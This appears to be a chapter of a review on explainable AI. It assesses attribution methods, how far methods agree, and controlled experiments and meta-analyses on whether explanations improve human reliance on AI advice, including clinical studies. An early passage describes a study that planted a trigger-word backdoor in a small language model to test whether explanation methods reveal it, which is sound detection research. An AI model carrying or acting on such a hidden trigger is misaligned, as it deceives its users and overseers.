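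Another way to avoid the problem is to build networks whose workings are known in advance. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) did this for a range of simple behaviours. Every method did well when the network computed a weighted sum. When one feature could cancel another, the average squared error was 0.47 for KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP scores, and 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same kind of score. The benchmark also showed that Captum, a popular software library, implemented one method differently from the method's original description. Captum's default version gave large scores to features that had no effect on the output.

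Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which obeyed the trigger more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. A good explanation method should assign nearly all of its score to the trigger word.

| Method | Share on the trigger, more reliable version | Share on the trigger, less reliable version |
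|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 100% | 7.8% |
| Shapley value sampling | 66.9% | 5.7% |
| LIME | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.0% | −0.6% |

The simplest method, deleting a word and looking at the output, beat every more elaborate one. None of the methods did well on the version of the model that had kept more of its abilities, which is presumably closer to one somebody would use. Every prompt in this test also contained the trigger, and explanations of prompts without it could not have revealed it.

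Researchers have also applied attribution methods to the internal features of language models, with mixed results so far. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 internal features with the effects of artificially strengthening or weakening each one. The size of a feature's score correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups), and the score's sign did not significantly predict the effect's direction.

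### Explanations as a debugging aid

These failures matter less if the aim is to find faults. One confirmed fault is enough to refute a general claim of safety, so even an unreliable explanation can be useful if it helps engineers decide where to look. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a fault they had created on purpose through their choice of training pictures. An engineer who sees such a result can add snow to pictures of other animals, count how many the classifier now labels as wolves, retrain it on better pictures and count again. The engineer can then use these counts, rather than the heatmap that prompted the test, as evidence in the safety case.

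Lee and colleagues found that attributions shift when a network takes a shortcut. They trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. In a standard image network, between 94% and 96% of the attribution fell inside the shape when the background was uninformative, but only around half did when the background usually indicated the answer. In a vision transformer, a newer design, only about 70% fell inside the shape even with uninformative backgrounds. So a user who sees 30% of the attribution on the background needs to know what is normal for that design before calling it a fault.

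In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults to test how well explanation methods reveal a fault nobody suspects. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the training images from children who had not reached puberty. They counted the network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other X-rays made the network assign more than 85% of them to the pre-puberty group. For comparison, they trained a network that ignored the tag.

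When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at X-rays that had it, the heatmaps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not rely on it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a map of the tag alone, plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that did not. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. The methods failed to reveal a subtler cue, a slight blur in the background, even when the researchers knew about it.

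Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been warned about possible cues, the median rating for a classifier with a planted fault was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Making people more hesitant is some benefit, but only one group clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. That group had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined with example images.

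*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to score explanation methods on cues unknown to the user, and reached a less pessimistic conclusion, that some methods may detect them. Both papers used planted cues, so neither shows how many faults remain in a real model after a search with heatmaps finds none, which is a number a safety case would need.

### When methods disagree

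Engineers who apply several explanation methods to the same decision often get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 of them had often run into this problem. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy weighed in favour of refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees did not mind if different methods produced different numbers, but they expected the same top features, in the same order and with effects in the same direction.

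Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures and compared six methods on four datasets. The simplest measure is the fraction of top features that two methods share, so two top-five lists with four features in common have an agreement of 0.8. This measure can overstate agreement. The data on criminal defendants had only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three, and agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Stricter measures showed less agreement. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings ran in opposite directions for some of a neural network's decisions about defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time.

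The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked people who worked with explanations which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

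*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains part of this by pointing out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so disagreement is expected. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between this output and the average. For the steering controller on a dull day, the gradient's 0 for glare and SHAP's 0.05 are both correct. Disagreement counts against a method only if the methods compute the same quantity with the same settings. The mathematics is therefore mostly not at fault, but a loan officer who sees two lists of "important features" cannot tell that they measure different things.

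Agreement among explanation methods is weak evidence that they are right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests explanations of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning but notes that methods in close agreement can all be wrong.

Switching models can change the explanation even when the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model on 20 datasets, looking only at cases where two models made the same prediction. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8.0% they had none in common. For some people in a census dataset, sex was among the top three features for one model but not for the other, so the result of a discrimination audit could depend on which model the auditor examined. The explanations may still be correct,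 because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and a faithful method should show the difference. But each explanation describes one particular model and may no longer apply after retraining.

### Readable models or more validation

Rudin's first argument for inherently interpretable models is that explanations of black boxes can be wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. She also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. On tabular data with meaningful features, many different models often predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

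From the point of view of safety, Rudin has an even better argument. A readable model shows its rule for every input at once, which no local explanation can do. An engineer with the steering formula on paper would notice the glare term and know to ask about bright days. Günther and colleagues' theorem also supports her, since it makes local explanations informative mainly where the model is already simple in some sense. (A function can be smooth and still have far too many parts for anyone to read.)

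The main reply to Rudin's advice is that nobody knows how to build readable models for many of the tasks people care about. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin herself, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but acknowledge that large language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable design. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding these systems. Researchers are developing language models that are interpretable by design, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Until they succeed, Rudin's advice will apply best to tasks like credit scoring and parole decisions, and least to X-ray analysis and chatbots.

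In medicine, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warned that when a heatmap highlights an area, doctors tend to assume the network found what they would have looked for there. They compared AI to paracetamol, which doctors have used for more than a century on the strength of trials and experience, without fully understanding how it works. They argued that thorough validation on patients from inside and outside the developer's hospital should likewise justify the use of a medical AI system. They still saw explanations as useful to developers and auditors who want to examine a model's general behaviour.

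Cinà and colleagues replied that explanations help people keep control of the systems they use, which validation alone cannot ensure. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) took a middle position in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*. They thought explanations could be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences and developers cannot test a system well enough before use, because a person might catch some of the problems. But they said explanations cannot guarantee properties such as fairness or robustness, and that extensive external validation might also be needed.

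Ghassemi and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question of evidence for safety, because validation measures errors directly. But validation can miss errors when the test data has the same quirks as the training data, as with the atheism posts and the chest drains. Someone then has to look at individual cases to find out what to measure, and explanations can help with that.

### What decision is the explanation for?

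Much of this argument stays muddled because people rarely specify what an explanation is meant to improve. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun that tries to fix this using decision theory. Researchers who propose a method should name a decision, the uncertain fact it depends on, and a rule for scoring the outcome, and describe how they expect people to use the explanation.

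A typical explanation is calculated from the input and the prediction. Under this framework, a perfectly rational person who already had both, and knew how inputs relate to outcomes, would gain nothing from it. Such explanations can help only because real people don't infer everything they could from the information they have.

Hullman wants researchers to calculate the most an explanation could improve decisions before they run experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network flags 100 X-rays and 80 of the flags are correct. Accepting every flag gives 80 right decisions. If an ideal reader of the same X-rays would get 95 right, an explanation of this kind can add at most 15. But if an ideal decision-maker who saw only the doctors' own verdicts would already get 93 right, the information the doctors are missing from the X-rays could add only two more right decisions. An experiment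 that finds no benefit from heatmaps would then reveal little about the heatmaps. If the gap is large, an experiment can show how much of it the explanations close.

The same discipline would help with approvals. A developer who submits heatmaps to a regulator for approval of X-ray software should be able to describe a heatmap that would change the regulator's decision.

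## Controlled experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

A doctor who sees a heatmap and agrees with the network might have agreed anyway. To measure the heatmap's effect, researchers need to compare the doctor's decision with what the doctor thought before seeing the network's answer, or with what similar doctors decide when they see the answer without a heatmap. Experiments on reliance make one or both of these comparisons.

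### Two measures of reliance

In the fullest version of such an experiment, each participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final judgement. Researchers randomly assign participants to see the advice with or without an explanation. If the two groups' behaviour differs by more than chance would produce, the explanations are the likely cause.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design to define two measures:

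- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. A perfect user scores 100% on both. Someone who always takes the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it gets the reverse scores.

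In a made-up example, a person and an AI disagree on 30 cases. The AI is right in 20 of them, and the person is right in the other 10.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (out of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Switches to wrong advice (out of 10) | 3 | 6 |
| Advice followed (out of 30) | 13 | 20 |
| Right final decisions (out of 30) | 17 | 18 |

Explanations raise relative AI reliance from 50% to 70% and lower relative self-reliance from 70% to 40%. People follow the advice about 50% more often but make only one more correct decision. If switching from a right answer to a wrong one did twice as much harm as failing to correct a wrong answer, the explanations would increase the total harm.

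The balance also depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages stay the same but the AI is right in 28 of the 30 disagreements, the explanations add between five and six correct switches and less than one wrong one. An explanation that merely persuades people to agree with the AI will therefore look excellent when the AI is accurate. It still makes people worse at catching the AI's errors, and a safety argument based on human oversight depends on their being good at this.

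### Does the team make better decisions?

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but they chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was right on eight. Half of the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that influenced the classifier.

The explanations helped people accept good advice. When the person was wrong and the classifier was right, people switched 38.9% of the time with explanations and 29.6% without (p = 0.05, barely significant). When the person was right and the classifier was wrong, people kept their answer 69.5% of the time with explanations and 71.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not just following the advice more often, because that would also have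 significantly lowered self-reliance. Supporters of XAI hope for this pattern. However, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real five-point fall in self-reliance.

The effect on decisions was small. Final accuracy was 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without, which is not a significant difference, and both were close to the 50% expected from guessing. People with explanations improved on their own first answers by about 2.5 points, while people without them got about 1.6 points worse. That contrast was significant, though the explanation group had started slightly lower. Ratings of trust in the AI were almost identical in the two groups.

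Many earlier papers had reported larger benefits. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight of them and found that the AI would have done better alone. In one experiment on fake reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI got 87%, and people with the AI's help got 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their score.

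Bansal and colleagues chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, extra bonuses started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn one by copying the AI.

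The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. One group saw highlights that a researcher had picked by hand, in case LIME's were too poor to help.

On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, and those who also saw LIME's explanation of the answer were 88% accurate. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than both the average person and the AI alone. But no kind of explanation, including the hand-picked highlights, was significantly better than showing just the answer and confidence.

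On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but averaging the results hid these opposite effects. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people anyway, and that participants may have learned to rely on it less.

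Schemmer and colleagues compared explanations with a verdict alone, while Bansal and colleagues compared them with a verdict and a confidence score. This difference matters because a confidence score may provide some of what an explanation adds to a verdict. The score must be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. The review classifiers' raw scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them using separate data with known answers.

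### Understanding a model and using it well

DARPA based its evaluation model on the assumption that people who understand a system better will make better decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments, mostly taken from real New York sales, with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. All versions of the model predicted the same price for nearly every apartment in the tests, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model.

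The simplest formula added up $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant. People who saw it were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

Participants then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a small apartment. People who saw a formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the inflated price less than people who did not see one. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to a tenth.

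In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with numbers, so they failed to notice that the apartment was unusual.

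The researchers had found this weakness by reading the formula. They saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit it. The readable model was very useful to people who had time to look for its faults, but it distracted people who were trying to price apartments. This fits Rudin's case for interpretable models if the reader is an engineer checking the model before release, but it weighs against counting on users to catch errors by reading the model as they work.

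Asking people to predict a system's output is still a popular way to evaluate explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared this method with a real decision. In one experiment, 183 people looked at pictures of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain percentage. In another, 102 people made the judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

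People predicting the AI's decision preferred the similar meals, while people making the decision themselves preferred the ingredient lists and trusted the AI more when it gave them. But when the AI was wrong, the decision-makers were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% with the lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Explanations helped overall in this study. People who saw them got 74% right, compared with 68% for people who saw only the advice and 46% for people with no AI. This is evidence in favour of explanations, but only 19 people were in the advice-only group, and the AI would have scored about 74% by itself.

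Much of the favourable evidence about explanations consists of ratings. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a careful experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw one of three types of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Given the experiment with meals, it would be rash to assume that the most satisfied participants would also catch the most errors.

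### The effort of checking

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues also had 11 people do the meal task in person while thinking aloud. Although these people were making real decisions, their preferences resembled those of the people who had predicted the AI's decisions. The researchers suspected that thinking aloud had made them pay more attention to the explanations than they normally would. If that is right, a big part of the problem is that people barely engage with explanations.

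Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to force people to engage with an AI's explanations. In their experiment, 199 participants looked at meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but a quarter of the time it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. In the simple designs, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. In the designs meant to make people think, participants had to ask for the suggestion, answer on their own first, or wait 30 seconds.

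This is how often people found the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On questions the AI got wrong, people with no help were right about half the time, while people given AI suggestions with explanations were hardly ever right. Making people think first recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions, which suggests that people became somewhat worse at accepting the AI's good suggestions.

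No group got suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made overreliance worse or just failed to help. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its interface by asking users what they like would probably have chosen one with more overreliance. The benefit of these designs was also greater for people who enjoy mental effort.

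Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, are more optimistic. They think overreliance is a choice that people make by weighing, often without noticing, the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

p × B > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the value of a right answer, and c is the cost of checking. Imagine that the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth 10 cents. If the only way to check is to solve the whole problem, and that feels like 15 cents' worth of work, people will just accept the answer. An explanation that cuts the work to 4 cents will make it worth their while to check.

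Across several studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as in many earlier experiments. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, especially when they were easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for being right. In a final study that measured the monetary value people placed on explanations, they valued them more when the explanations were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

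This is the best evidence that explanations can improve reliance, and it helps explain several disappointing results. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading a written argument about a text can take as much effort as answering the question yourself. Adding up the calories in a list of ingredients is about as hard as guessing the total for the meal. In both cases, the explanation gives people more to read without making the answer easier to check.

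But maze solutions are unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. A reader can also check a quotation by looking it up. But a lender can't check a prediction that somebody will default on a loan in the same way, because no explanation can show in advance whether the default will happen.

X-rays fall somewhere in between. If a network reports a collapsed lung, a heatmap may show the doctor the faint line that confirms it. If the network reports that the lung is fine, the doctor has to check the whole lung even with a heatmap. These negative results include the collapsed lungs that the network missed, which could be fatal.

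Where an answer is easy to check, a program can often check it. A few lines of code could test every route through a maze, for example. A safety case could then rely on that check as a runtime monitor, and the explanation for users would matter much less.

### Experiments with clinicians

Most of these participants were members of the public doing small online tasks, and trained professionals might use explanations better. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a 2023 study in JAMA. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the AI's predictions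 and 231 to see only the predictions.

Some of the predictions came from models that the team had deliberately biased. One of these models, described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

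The heatmaps mostly did not protect clinicians from the biased models' errors. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. A normal model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore reduced the loss by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The range of plausible effects runs from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so a moderate benefit is still possible. According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

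This result especially weakens the hope that users will act as a safety check, because qualified users missed a real fault that the explanation pointed to. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour's view that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. Each clinician in the study saw only three patients with biased predictions, whereas an engineer who looked at hundreds of these heatmaps might well notice that they kept highlighting bones.

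Specialists have also gained little from saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from the predictions was significant, but the further gain from adding saliency maps was not.

The type of explanation may make a difference. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a saliency map for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20. The participants were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, since non-specialists are most likely to need such a system.

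Written explanations alone caused significant overreliance. Adding a saliency map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four conditions. This result favours XAI. The combination may have helped partly because it was easier to check. A doctor can more easily check a sentence about fluid at the base of the left lung if a map marks the spot, and has reason to doubt the sentence if the map marks the wrong place.

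Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's diagnosis was right. In one case the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanations helped people spot the mistake. In another it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, but its explanations were mostly accurate, and people were more inclined to agree with it. Explanations helped when good ones came with right diagnoses and bad ones with wrong diagnoses, and did harm when the pairing was reversed.

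An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on something about the system that users cannot see. To learn how often the AI gives a good explanation for a wrong diagnosis, a hospital would need someone to test it on cases with known answers. Even an explanation that is correct in every detail can support the wrong conclusion.

### Explanations from language models

The written explanations in Kayser's study came from a model trained on radiologists' reports, so they sounded like a radiologist's writing. Chatbots can now give a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In a large preregistered experiment summarised in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

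Both findings fit the account based on the effort of checking. A source gives readers something to look up, and they can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. But as language models get better at writing consistent text, their remaining errors may be harder to notice through contradictions.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more (a weak correlation of 0.26), while people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence. Still, a developer with room on the screen for only one has some reason to choose a link to the evidence over an explanation.

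*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why results for right and wrong advice should be separated. Participants received the AI's advice either as a single combined answer or broken into parts. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for the combined advice and 3.8 points for the separate parts. But explanations did not make people better at overriding the AI when it was wrong, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper cautions against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

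Schemmer and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2023, using highlighted words instead of written explanations. In both experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supportive explanations only when a user's trust in the AI is low, in the hope that people will reject good advice less often while limiting how much more bad advice they accept. This use of persuasion is sensible once someone has established that the AI is good.

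Warnings and prompts have had mixed results with language models too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which three interventions each reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when it was right.

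### What short experiments cannot show

These experiments are good for comparing two screens, but much less good for predicting what will happen when people use a system at work for a year. In Bansal's experiment, judging a review took about 17 seconds, and participants saw after every answer whether they had been right. A bank may have to wait years to learn that it should have rejected a loan, and a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient. People learn when to rely on a system partly from feedback, so participants in a laboratory can learn this in a way that people at work cannot.

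The stakes also differ, which probably affects the results in both directions. A few cents for a right answer is a weaker incentive than responsibility for a patient. Since people in the maze experiments checked more when they earned more, professionals might rely on wrong advice less than these experiments suggest. But the maze experiments didn't reproduce the time pressure of a full waiting room, which makes checking harder. Kayser and colleagues also did something hospitals don't do, which was to ask after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been, partly to make sure that people engaged with it.

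Researchers also choose which errors people see. Buçinca's AI always made the same kind of mistake, the overpriced apartment was made up, and Jabbour's models had faults that the team considered obvious. Each experiment measures how often people catch those particular errors. A real system's errors may be easier or harder to catch, and the developer has no list of them.

The hardest problem is deciding how often the AI should be wrong. It was wrong a quarter of the time in the meal experiments, 30% of the time in Kayser's and half the time in Schemmer's. Researchers need errors to be common to have enough to count, but frequent errors probably keep people more alert than they would be at work.

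In the earlier drone example, dangerous routes came up once in 1,000 missions, and operators rejected 60% of them. To measure that 60% to within five percentage points, researchers would need to watch operators accept or reject about 370 dangerous routes, which would take about 370,000 missions. They could plant extra dangerous routes to save time, but then they would be measuring how well people catch errors when errors are common.

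## What the pooled results show

A single experiment on explanations is often too small to detect a modest benefit or harm. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate, which can be much more precise. It can also show whether carefully run experiments get different results from careless ones.

### Putting experiments on one scale

Experiments on explanations use different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A gain of two percentage points is impressive on a task where everybody scores about the same, and trivial on one where scores range from 30% to 90%. Meta-analysts therefore divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The result is the standardised mean difference, or SMD:

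SMD = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

In an invented example, people with explanations average 76% and people without them average 74%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.2.

If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, an SMD also gives the probability that a randomly chosen person with explanations scored higher than a randomly chosen person without them. That probability is Φ(SMD/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An SMD of 0 gives 50%, and an SMD of 0.2 gives about 56%.

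The analyst then averages the SMDs, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the analyses of explanations, the analysts assume that the true effect differs between experiments and estimate the average of those effects, so the result depends on which tasks and screens researchers happened to test.

### Most of the gain comes from the AI's answer

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study gave different groups of people different kinds of help and counted how many decisions were right. Haag left out experiments in which people only predicted the AI's output, the method that had misled researchers in the experiment with meals.

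| AI with explanations, compared with | Participants | SMD (95% interval) | Chance that a random person with explanations does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 64% |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 52.5% |

The first comparison includes the benefit of the AI's answer, so a company that compares staff using its explained product with unaided staff will mostly measure the effect of the answer. The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. If the standard deviation of accuracy is 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is 0.9 percentage points, or about one more right answer in every 110 decisions.

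Four years earlier, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) included only nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found an SMD of 0.59 compared with no help and 0.07 compared with AI without explanations. The second estimate, based on 999 people, had a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so they reported no significant effect. Haag's estimate, based on almost eight times as many people, is nearly the same, but its interval is narrow enough to exclude zero.

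This agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because the two analyses share some articles. They also distinguish AI from explainable AI differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted showing the AI's confidence as a kind of explanation, while Haag's comparison group includes people who saw a confidence score, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation. Feature attributions had an SMD of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions was significantly above zero, but the intervals for the other two types were so wide that those types could be equally good. Haag suggests that the match between an explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. The maze experiments make this plausible, but the pooled data did not test it.

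### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist from medical research. Studies lost marks for not describing how they assigned people to groups, for example, or for excluding many participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Studies | SMD, explanations added to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

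The estimate for low-risk studies did not differ significantly from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.14). The differences between the three groups were larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.02). When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15). So the claim that explanations improve accuracy on average depends partly on the four least reliable studies.

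Four studies are not many, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Haag also rated the studies leniently, counting one as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a published plan. But a large average benefit now looks unlikely for decisions like these. Even at the top of the interval for the low-risk studies, 0.14, a random person with explanations would have only a 54% chance of doing better than a random person without them.

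Counting favourable studies gives a much more positive impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies (68%) reported a positive effect on diagnosis. In one of its examples, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% when they worked alone to 88.5% when they had both the AI's predictions and saliency maps, so the gain includes the benefit of the predictions.

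### What the average hides

A small average effect can mean that explanations nearly always help a little, or that some help a lot and others do harm. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another, similar study would probably fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74. At the bottom of that range, a random person with explanations would do better than a random person without them 34% of the time, and at the top, 70%.

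Haag's larger collection is more consistent. Chance would explain only about half of the variation between its results, but when Haag removed five unusual results, the unexplained share fell to 15% and the SMD hardly changed, at 0.10. Most of the studies therefore fit a small benefit, with a few real exceptions or flukes. A real exception could be very valuable to the system's users, and a designer would want to know what caused it.

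Some cases outside the pooled data are also promising. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. This is a useful gain for specialists, but only 34 of the 76 did better with explanations, and 20 did worse. The same doctors worked under both conditions, a design Haag excluded because practice in one condition can affect results in the other.

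### Do explanations need feedback?

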